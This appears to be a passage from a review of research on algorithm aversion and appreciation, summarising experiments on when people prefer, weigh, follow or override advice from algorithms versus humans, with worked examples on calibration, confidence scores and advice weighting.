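When officers were the convention, 55% of participants who read about an officer's errors still recommended officers for the future, while 11% of those who read about an algorithm's errors recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the convention, the figures were 18% and 19%. In the other case, about inspecting loudspeakers, the gap reversed, with 7% still recommending the human inspector and 31% the algorithm. Participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than the human's even where algorithms were the convention, but the difference was smaller.

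Convention seems to affect whom people would keep more than how severely they judge an error. The evidence is fairly weak because the participants had nothing at stake and never used a model themselves, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. The description also said that the system depended on the conventional method, which gave participants a practical reason to keep it.

### When people can use part of the advice

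If seeing errors turns people against algorithms in general, it should also lower the weight they give to an algorithm's advice in judge-advisor experiments, where they can move their own estimate partway toward the advice. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (2025), found little sign of this in earlier work. Most judge-advisor studies report either no difference between human and algorithmic advice or *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Schultze and Darrah see methodological problems in the few that report aversion. Few judge-advisor studies let participants find out that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which might explain the missing effect. Schultze and Darrah ran a preregistered study in which participants could find this out, and again found appreciation.

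*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports the same outcome from two preregistered studies. The studies were meant to test whether combining human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion, but participants showed no aversion and gave the combined advice no more weight than the algorithm's alone. Both reports are conference talks by overlapping teams and may describe some of the same data, so they should not count as three independent failures to find aversion.

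Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), followed people for longer. Their participants played the manager of a flood defence organisation who had to predict a river's next high or low point and stack sandbags to match. Over ten judge-advisor rounds, both groups received identical advice, but one was told it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from an expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, where anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but good in the other nine.

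The bad forecast did not reduce participants' reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert. Between the second round and the last, the weight they gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's. But that estimate is uncertain, and with only 87 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference after the first round. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods beside each forecast, which may have helped them treat the bad one as an exception. And they did not start with higher expectations of the algorithm than of the expert, so there was no extra confidence in the algorithm for an error to undermine.

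In a forecasting experiment, Prahl and Van Swol (2017), *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, participants reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Together with *Watch Me Improve*, this suggests that the reaction to errors can also appear outside all-or-nothing bets, though it doesn't appear reliably.

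The effect may be so much clearer in the 2015 experiments partly because a bet turns a small change of mind into a complete switch. Suppose an admissions officer trusts the model slightly more than herself and gives its advice a weight of 0.55. After watching it miss a few times, she lowers the weight to 0.45. Her final estimates will hardly change, but if she has to bet everything on one source, she will now bet on herself. In the MBA study, people without practice rated their confidence in the model 0.34 points higher than their confidence in themselves on the five-point scale, and 65% of them chose the model. Among those who had seen both perform, the two ratings were practically equal, and 23% chose the model. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

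The experiments also compare different things. A judge-advisor study usually compares an algorithm with another adviser, and participants can rely on their own estimate in either case. Most of the 2015 studies compared the model with the participant. Someone can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still prefer their own judgment to the algorithm's. In the flood experiment, participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.40 and the expert 0.31, which counts as algorithm appreciation, but both groups stayed closer to their own forecasts than to the advice.

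Finally, people who bet on the model commit to predictions they have not seen and cannot correct. *Not So Averse After All* makes a related objection to the traditional way of measuring aversion, which asks people to give up their own forecast for another. If this loss of control is what bothers people, they should be more willing to use a model when they can change its answers.

### Letting people adjust the predictions

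Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested this with another set of betting experiments. In the first, 288 people in a laboratory predicted 20 high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. The experimenters told them that the model's predictions missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When choosing the model meant accepting its predictions unchanged, only 32% of participants chose it. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule ten of the 20.

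An online study with 1,040 people and the airline task gave similar results. The model was chosen by 47% of participants when they couldn't change it, 75% when they could adjust it by up to five ranks, and 77% when they could overrule ten predictions. In a third study, with 816 people and the mathematics scores, how much participants could adjust the predictions hardly mattered. Again 47% chose the unchangeable model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Two percentiles is very small compared with the model's error of 17.5, and participants who had that option changed the predictions by only 1.33 on average.

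The first study also included a group who saw the model's prediction for each student and could use it as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who predicted without seeing it. In this one experiment, with one model, most people refused to commit to the model's predictions, but people who could see and change them stayed fairly close. This supports the view that an all-or-nothing choice makes people seem less willing to use a model than they are.

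In a fourth study, 818 people made ten predictions using a method the experimenters assigned, then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had to use its predictions as given.

Later attempts to give people control have had mixed results. A study with the same main title, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, repeated the adjustment experiment on two online platforms and only partly confirmed the original result. Letting users choose the training algorithm also reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Offering control over both the training and the predictions worked no better than offering either one alone. *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, a conference poster (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025), found that prior experience with a decision aid lowered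 trust in it and that being able to customise the aid made no significant difference.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, with 89 measured effects. The interventions had a small average effect of 0.23. On the scale usual for such comparisons, this means they moved people toward the algorithm by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest average effect, at 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

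Neither of these tells a person whether a particular prediction is right. They would also make a bad model more popular, as would a "learning" label, which a vendor can attach to any product. The adjustment experiments raised accuracy mainly because the model was better than the participants, so almost anything that kept their predictions close to the model's improved them. Even then, greater use of the model did not always improve accuracy. In the airline version, letting participants overrule ten predictions raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could only use the model unchanged or reject it. Some of those who chose the model made large changes that cancelled the benefit. Helping people correct only the model's actual mistakes is harder than getting them to accept the model.

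In the fourth adjustment study, people who had to use the model's predictions unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it after seeing how far off it had been. People who could adjust the predictions did not, even though their results were slightly worse. Dietvorst and colleagues consider this tolerance of error a benefit, and it is when the model is more accurate than its users. But if the model's accuracy later drops, people whose confidence no longer responds to bad results will take longer to stop using it.

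## Do people give more weight to an algorithm's advice or a person's?

People who have not seen either adviser perform usually give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from other lay people. The main evidence comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which named this tendency. People discount advice from almost anyone, so someone who rejects a model's forecast may not distrust models in particular. Logg and colleagues therefore gave people identical advice and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people.

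### One number, two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Accurate final guesses earned a place in a raffle for $10. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and the man actually weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate of past participants, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

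Participants moved 45% of the way to the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from people. Their confidence rose by about 9 points out of 100 with the algorithm's advice and 4 with people's. Logg and colleagues then tested questions that seem less suited to calculation. In one experiment, people predicted where ten songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100 chart. In another, they read a description of one person, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable that person would find the date. The advice was again an average of other people's answers.

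| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How heavy a man was | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The human advice in all three experiments came from a crowd, so participants weren't just preferring many opinions to one. They may have assumed that the algorithm had better data, particularly in the song and dating experiments, where the label said only that an algorithm had made the estimate. That assumption can't easily explain the result of the first experiment, where both labels mentioned past participants' estimates.

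Researchers in the field did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 of them, mainly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement and decision making, and showed them the materials from the dating experiment. They explained how to calculate weight on advice and offered a better chance at a $100 bonus for more accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People had given the human advice about 0.12 less weight than the algorithm's. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

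People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it far too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues disclosed where the advice came from. The human advice was the guess of one person picked at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice was based on all 314 guesses. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's advice a weight of 0.24.

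The best weight for a single stranger is about 0.5, since the stranger is on average as accurate as the participant. If the errors of the 314 people are unbiased and independent, averaging them divides the expected squared error by 314, so the best weight for the algorithm is

w = 1 / (1 + 1/314) ≈ 0.997

Participants therefore gave the person's advice about 0.26 less weight than was best and the algorithm's about 0.66 less, so they underused the algorithm more even though they gave it more weight. The true best weight for the algorithm is somewhat lower than 0.997, because people looking at the same photograph tend to make similar mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. But it is certainly far above the 0.34 that participants gave it.

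### When the alternative is oneself

People's preference for algorithms shrinks when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 aversion experiments. Before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state they would rank, their 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

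Participants rated their confidence in the algorithm about the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of 5. Their confidence in the human differed more, averaging 2.86 for themselves and 2.53 for the other participant. So a smaller share chose the algorithm over themselves more because they rated their own ability higher than because they rated the algorithm lower. They had little reason to rate themselves higher, since they had not yet tried the task.

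The effect also disappeared among professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts about 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The online workers again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave unusually little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other forecasters.

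This reduced their accuracy relative to the lay group. With human advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice the lay participants did better. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals paid for ignoring good advice. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, however, as their own accuracy measure makes clear. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

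Brier score = 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and saying 50% always scores 0.5. The advice put the Tesla event at 20% (it didn't happen), the sanctions at 12% (they came two days before the deadline) and Brexit at 54% (it happened). Its scores were 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68. Someone who had answered 50% to every question would have beaten the advice. With only three questions, one of which the advice got badly wrong, the experiment can't show how much accuracy professionals usually lose by discounting advice.

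The groups differed in more than expertise. For example, the professionals were older on average, and only three of the 70 were women. The better-supported finding is that these professionals were reluctant to take advice from anyone, which is different from an aversion to algorithms.

### Why other experiments find aversion

Logg and colleagues point out that their results conflict much less with the 2015 experiments than they seem to. The people who showed aversion in those experiments had watched the model make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants never saw how accurate the algorithm had been.

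Whether the alternative to the algorithm is a stranger's estimate or the participant's own matters at least as much as whether the participant has seen the algorithm err. In the airline task, replacing a stranger's estimate with the participant's own lowered the share who chose the algorithm by 22 percentage points. In the large 2015 airline study, watching the model perform lowered it by about 15 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. In most of the 2015 studies, people chose between their own judgement and a model they had seen err, while Logg's first three experiments had neither condition.

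Who the human adviser is also matters. Logg and colleagues used lay people as advisers, because nobody knows how much weight a single doctor's or analyst's advice deserves. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies in which people preferred advice from human experts to advice from AI, more strongly in health care than in finance. But they changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to the AI in both fields. Participants said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones, so the stronger preference in health care may reflect trust in doctors rather than a particular dislike of medical AI.

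Having to choose between an algorithm and a person does not by itself make people averse to the algorithm. In another of Logg's experiments, students who had guessed the man's weight could choose advice from an algorithm or from one other participant, and 75% chose the algorithm. Students who were assigned an adviser gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and the other participant's 0.35. As with the all-or-nothing bets of 2015, though, the choice made the preference look larger than the moderate difference in weight did.

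The average weight people give to advice can also reflect two decisions, whether to consider the advice at all and how to use it. Zou and colleagues at Stanford studied how more than 1,100 crowdworkers used suggestions from an AI and equivalent suggestions from a group of people. Participants' beliefs about whether people or AI did better at a task affected whether they considered the advice. Once they did, they used both kinds in much the same way. Zou and colleagues call this a two-stage "activation-integration" process.

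Suppose that in Logg's first experiment 60% of people used the algorithm's advice, 40% used the crowd's, and everyone who used either moved 75% of the way toward it. The average weights would be 0.45 and 0.30, the same as Logg and colleagues found, even though people who used the algorithm's advice gave it no more weight than people who used the crowd's. The averages alone would not reveal that the label mostly changed how many people used the advice.

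### Ability and personal treatment

Whose advice people prefer also depends on the kind of task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on their friends over computer recommendations for books, films and jokes. They also cite studies in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain such differences with a meta-analysis of 163 studies, including the 2015 aversion experiments and Logg's.

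Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that the AI is more capable and that the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an article about the research, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large data sets but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says that people want to feel unique and think of AI as working by rote, so they doubt that it can grasp their particular situation. MIT Sloan reports that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI identifies skin cancer more accurately.

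The table gives the average effects after the researchers removed eight outliers. The measure is *d*, the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. A positive number means people preferred AI. The last column shows the range in which about 80% of new studies of that type would fall.

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average *d* | Range for 80% of new studies |
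|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row is the most informative. People who want personal treatment still prefer a human when they think AI is better at the job, which is more surprising than people preferring AI less when they think it is worse. A vendor who answers patients' doubts with accuracy figures may therefore not address their wish for personal treatment.

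The averages were similar when the researchers set the boundaries between the groups differently or excluded lower-quality studies. They also tried replacing one or both of their dimensions with how much a task involves logic or emotion, which 13 coders rated for 93 kinds of decision. None of these combinations significantly predicted when people would prefer AI, so the original framework did better than at least one obvious alternative.

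The framework predicts individual studies much less well. Even for tasks in the top row, where it predicts appreciation, the range includes modest aversion. No one randomly assigned tasks to be personal or impersonal, and job interviews differ from fraud detection in many other ways, including who benefits and the consequences of a mistake. Logg's dating experiment is also hard to place. Predicting attraction sounds very personal, but people still gave the algorithm more weight, perhaps because they were judging someone else's date.

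Many of the 163 studies also measure reactions to AI where no one is being advised, such as job applicants' reactions to automated interviews, readers' opinions of computer-written news and passengers' trust in self-driving cars. A job applicant rejected by an AI has no prediction to follow or override, so her sense that a machine treated her unfairly is weak evidence about what an admissions officer will do with a model's estimate.

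### Is resistance fading?

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research by Zehnle and colleagues, found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21) across 440 effects and 76,142 participants. If responses follow a bell curve, and we pick at random one person who judged an AI and one who judged a human, the AI will get the better rating about 44% of the time.

The average covers two decades of experiments, during which the aversion weakened. In the most recent years it was close to zero. The change was clearest for judgements about performance and competence, as one would expect if consumers were noticing that the technology had improved. However, researchers in different years also studied different products and asked different questions, so the trend doesn't prove that the same people would have changed their minds.

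Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies. They argue that resistance is often a product of how researchers study it. A participant who reads a paragraph about an imaginary robot surgeon knows little except that the surgeon is a robot. In a more realistic setting, she would also have an actual answer or service to judge, so the AI label would be a smaller part of what she knew. If this is right, surveys and short written scenarios exaggerate how much people resist AI in practice.

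The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical form, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated tangible robots more than intangible algorithms. Zehnle's team looked only at consumers, whereas Qin's also included employees, job applicants and others, which may account for some of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, neither finding is a good basis for predicting how people will respond to a particular robot. Qin's team also found more appreciation of AI in countries with lower unemployment. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many other ways that could also explain the finding.

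### What people prefer and what they use

People can prefer a human adviser and still follow an AI just as much. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, published three experiments on this in November 2026, with more than 1,250 participants in total. According to a Russian news report, *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied an investment in which they could win or lose real money, and provisionally decided how much to put in. After receiving a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, they could change the amount.

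In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations influenced participants about as much as the human's. Musso and Kappes also measured trust in one of them, and found that people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. They suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how useful a particular recommendation seems.

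The difference between the two questions may also explain part of this result. An investor who thinks a human adviser is slightly better than an AI will choose the human whenever she can have either. If an experimenter assigns her the AI, she only has to decide whether its recommendation improves on her own guess. She can think it does and still believe the human is the better adviser.

An earlier conference poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), reports two similar experiments, which may be among the three. In the first, 138 participants invested over 32 rounds, and in the second, 578 invested over 26. Participants in the first experiment slightly preferred a human adviser, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight on advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers.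 People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they favoured, but stated preferences are little help in predicting the behaviour of the many people near the middle of the scale. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers.

Other experiments on financial advice have found larger differences, some favoring the algorithm and some favoring the person. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real incentives. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The researchers think people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Participants' preference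 for ChatGPT's advice weakened when they saw partway through how the investments were performing.

Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi found the opposite pattern among 3,600 Americans, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). Participants saw forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, attributed to human analysts, an AI or both. The forecasts were identical, but people responded less when an AI was involved. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts than others did.

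So even within finance, experiments have found that people follow AI less than humans, about as much, or more. Verdickt and Stradi measured beliefs about the market, while Musso and Kappes measured changes in investments. Aversion can also appear when people act, though. The American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, reports a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it, but not among bystanders who only evaluated it. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants who only evaluated answers to economic questions also did not systematically favour answers labelled as human.

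Musso and Kappes did not examine the quality of the AI's investment advice, so their results don't show whether participants were right to follow it. In these experiments, disliking AI mostly didn't make people follow its advice less, so it would do little to protect them from bad advice. Knowing that an adviser has a stake in the decision doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice.

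## What makes someone follow one prediction and override another?

Whether or not an admissions officer likes a model, she follows some of its predictions and overrides others. For each applicant, she has her own view, a sense of how sure she is, and perhaps some information about the model. Researchers have varied these factors separately and found that many of them affect whether people follow a prediction, but few help people identify the predictions that are wrong.

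### Confidence in one's own answer

People are more likely to override a prediction when they are confident in their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would adopt it by about 42%. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to 37%, and two more points would lower it to 25%. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, and the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing its answers.

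Overriding when sure makes sense if the feeling is a good guide. Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, a person is right on 90% of the answers she feels 90% sure about. To measure this, researchers sort answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Suppose the officer feels 90% sure about 50 applicants and is right on 35 of them (70%). She feels 60% sure about another 50 and is right on 30 (60%). Then

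calibration error = (50/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

If the model is right on 80% of each group, she will think she does better than the model on the first 50 applicants. If she keeps her own answers there, she gets 35 right instead of the 40 she would get right by following the model.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's misjudged confidence in their own answers. In their first study, participants predicted people's incomes, and those whose confidence didn't match their correctness made more errors. The researchers then tested three exercises without an AI. Asking people to consider the opposite answer and giving them feedback on their calibration both brought confidence closer to accuracy, although people found the first more demanding and liked it less. In a final study with an AI, calibrating people's confidence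 reduced under-reliance and improved their performance, but it did not reduce over-reliance. One likely explanation is that doubting their own answers gives people a reason to switch to the model's answer but doesn't help them notice when that answer is wrong.

People also sometimes give up answers they would normally get right. In a crowd-comparison task in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants without a recommendation were right 71.9% of the time, and those given a wrong recommendation did 36% worse. Even machine learning experts followed wrong recommendations against their own intuition.

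A conflicting prediction may lower people's confidence even when they don't change their answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published that August. After a short conversation with another player, participants predicted how much money that player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI advice, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially those who rejected the advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the drop could come from answering the same question twice.

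Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The advice was not based on any analysis of the conversation, so even unsure participants had no good reason to follow it.

### Agreement with one's own answers

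People who never learn the outcomes need some other way to judge a model. A college, for example, can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own judgment.

In the first experiment, 301 online participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. An earlier group of 315 people had shown which cases most people felt confident about. The researchers picked 20 of these, including six that most people confidently got wrong. Participants saw one of three models, each right on 14 of the 20 cases, and received no feedback on accuracy.

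| Model | Agrees with most people (of 20) | Right where most people are right (of 14) | Right where most people are wrong (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Participants then judged ten harder cases, on which all three models made the same predictions. Those who had seen the high-agreement model switched to its answers about half a standard deviation more often than those who had seen the low-agreement model. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rated it as more accurate and competent. Yet this model had been the least useful of the three in the first 20 cases. It made all six of the majority's mistakes, so it could not correct any of them, while the low-agreement model was right on all six.

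Agreement can still be useful evidence. If a person is right with probability *p*, a model is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

probability of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A person can learn something about a model from how often she agrees with it on cases she feels sure about. If she is right on 90% of those cases, she will agree with an 80%-accurate model on 74% of them and with a 60%-accurate model on 58%. But if she is only guessing, she will agree with a model about half the time, however accurate it is. And if she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement will make the model look better than it is.

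When people learn how accurate a model is, they may stop judging it by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that the model had gotten either 50% or 80% of those cases right. Participants followed the more accurate model more, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a detectable effect. But *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that agreement affected trust in advisers even when participants received feedback after every trial. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings reflected how much the advisers agreed with them but not how accurate the advisers were.

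### What people hear about a model and what they see

Vendors usually report a model's accuracy on *held-out data*, past cases the developers kept out of its training. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much this figure affects people before and after they see the model perform, in three preregistered experiments using the speed-dating task.

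In one experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions, each time answering before and after seeing the model's prediction. Some read that the model's accuracy on held-out data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. Participants who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. After 20 cases, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%. The stated accuracy then mattered much less, accounting for about 1.4% of the variation in switch rates, compared with about 6% before the feedback.

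After the feedback, participants in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This is probably because they compared its score with their own, and only 3.4% of participants had matched or beaten it.

The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. After participants saw the model get all 20 cases right, the stated figure affected how often they followed it. After they saw it get only 55% right, the figure had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figure was either 50% or 90%, and with this wider gap it had an effect even after the model performed poorly. The accuracy participants observed also affected them, whichever figure they had read.

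People have good reason to give weight to a model's record in actual use, because the held-out data may differ from the cases at hand. But 20 cases is a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get 14 or fewer of them right about one time in five, and 18 or more right about as often. Someone who treats the accuracy on those 20 cases as the model's true accuracy may abandon a good model because of bad luck.

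People may also misread an accuracy figure. In a deception-detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted the machine's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the percentage as a frequency mostly removed this effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the AI or how accurate person and AI were together.

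*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* examines the same subject in human-in-the-loop systems, where a person helps produce the advice. An accuracy figure is harder to interpret in these systems because it could describe the model alone or the model and the person together.

### A score for each prediction

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every applicant, so the officer can't use it to tell which predictions to doubt. Many models can also give a *confidence score*, an estimate of the probability that a particular prediction is right. The score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions with that score turn out right.

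*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether confidence scores help. The researchers asked 72 online participants to predict whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more, choosing each time between their own prediction and the model's. Those in the score groups saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers checked that the scores were well calibrated and chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%.

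Participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every score level when they couldn't see the scores, but much more often above 80% when they could. Participants also relied on the scores when they had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. Designers hope for this pattern, but final accuracy did not detectably improve.

The likely explanation is that the same cases were hard for both participants and the model. Participants were right on 65% of cases and the model on 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. A low confidence score correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but participants' own answers were even less reliable on those cases. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the model already, so being more willing to switch changed few answers.

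An invented example shows why overlapping errors matter. Two officers are each right on 65 of 100 applicants. Both use the same model, which is right on 75 and has perfectly calibrated scores.

| Model's score | Applicants | Model right | Right, officer who finds the same cases hard | Right, officer who finds other cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 35 |
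| Total | 100 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

If the officer with the same weak spots as the model goes only by the score, the best she can do is follow the model every time, which gives her 75 correct decisions. The other officer can follow the model when its score is 90% and keep her own answers when it is 60%, which gives her 45 + 35 = 80. Both officers see the same scores, but only the second is more accurate than the model when the score is 60%.

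Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by hiding the person's marital status from the model and telling participants that they had this extra fact. This made no significant difference to how often they switched. Marital status was the model's most important input, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage over the model. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight groups, and could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

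Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores don't help people decide which predictions to follow if every prediction gets the same score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore examines *metacognitive sensitivity*, which measures how much a model's confidence scores differ between correct and wrong predictions.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that confidence scores had much weaker effects on behaviour. Its 1,224 online participants did the speed-dating task with a model whose scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. In the groups whose model did poorly on the first 20 cases, high scores raised participants' belief that its predictions were right by about 7 percentage points, but barely changed how often they switched to its predictions. Stating the model's accuracy as 90% instead of 60% raised the switch rate by 5.5 points.

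The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Zhang's participants saw scores from 50% to 100% and could use them to compare one prediction with another. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones. Their result suggests that people are not much more likely to follow a model that is generally confident, but it doesn't show whether people use the scores to choose between its predictions.

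### Hard cases and rare events

People also rely more on advice when a question is hard. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,500 people in total estimated the number of people in photographs. They received advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a large crowd. In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. In all three, difficulty increased the weight they gave to algorithmic advice by about 0.04 more than the weight they gave to crowd advice.

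In the first two experiments the advice was always the exact answer, so participants were right to use it more when their own guesses got worse. A real model may also make larger errors on the photographs that people find hard. The best weight to give its prediction depends on the person's errors relative to the model's, so if both make errors twice as large on hard photographs, the best weight stays the same. Feeling that a case is hard is a good reason to move toward the model only if the model's errors grow by a smaller factor than the person's.

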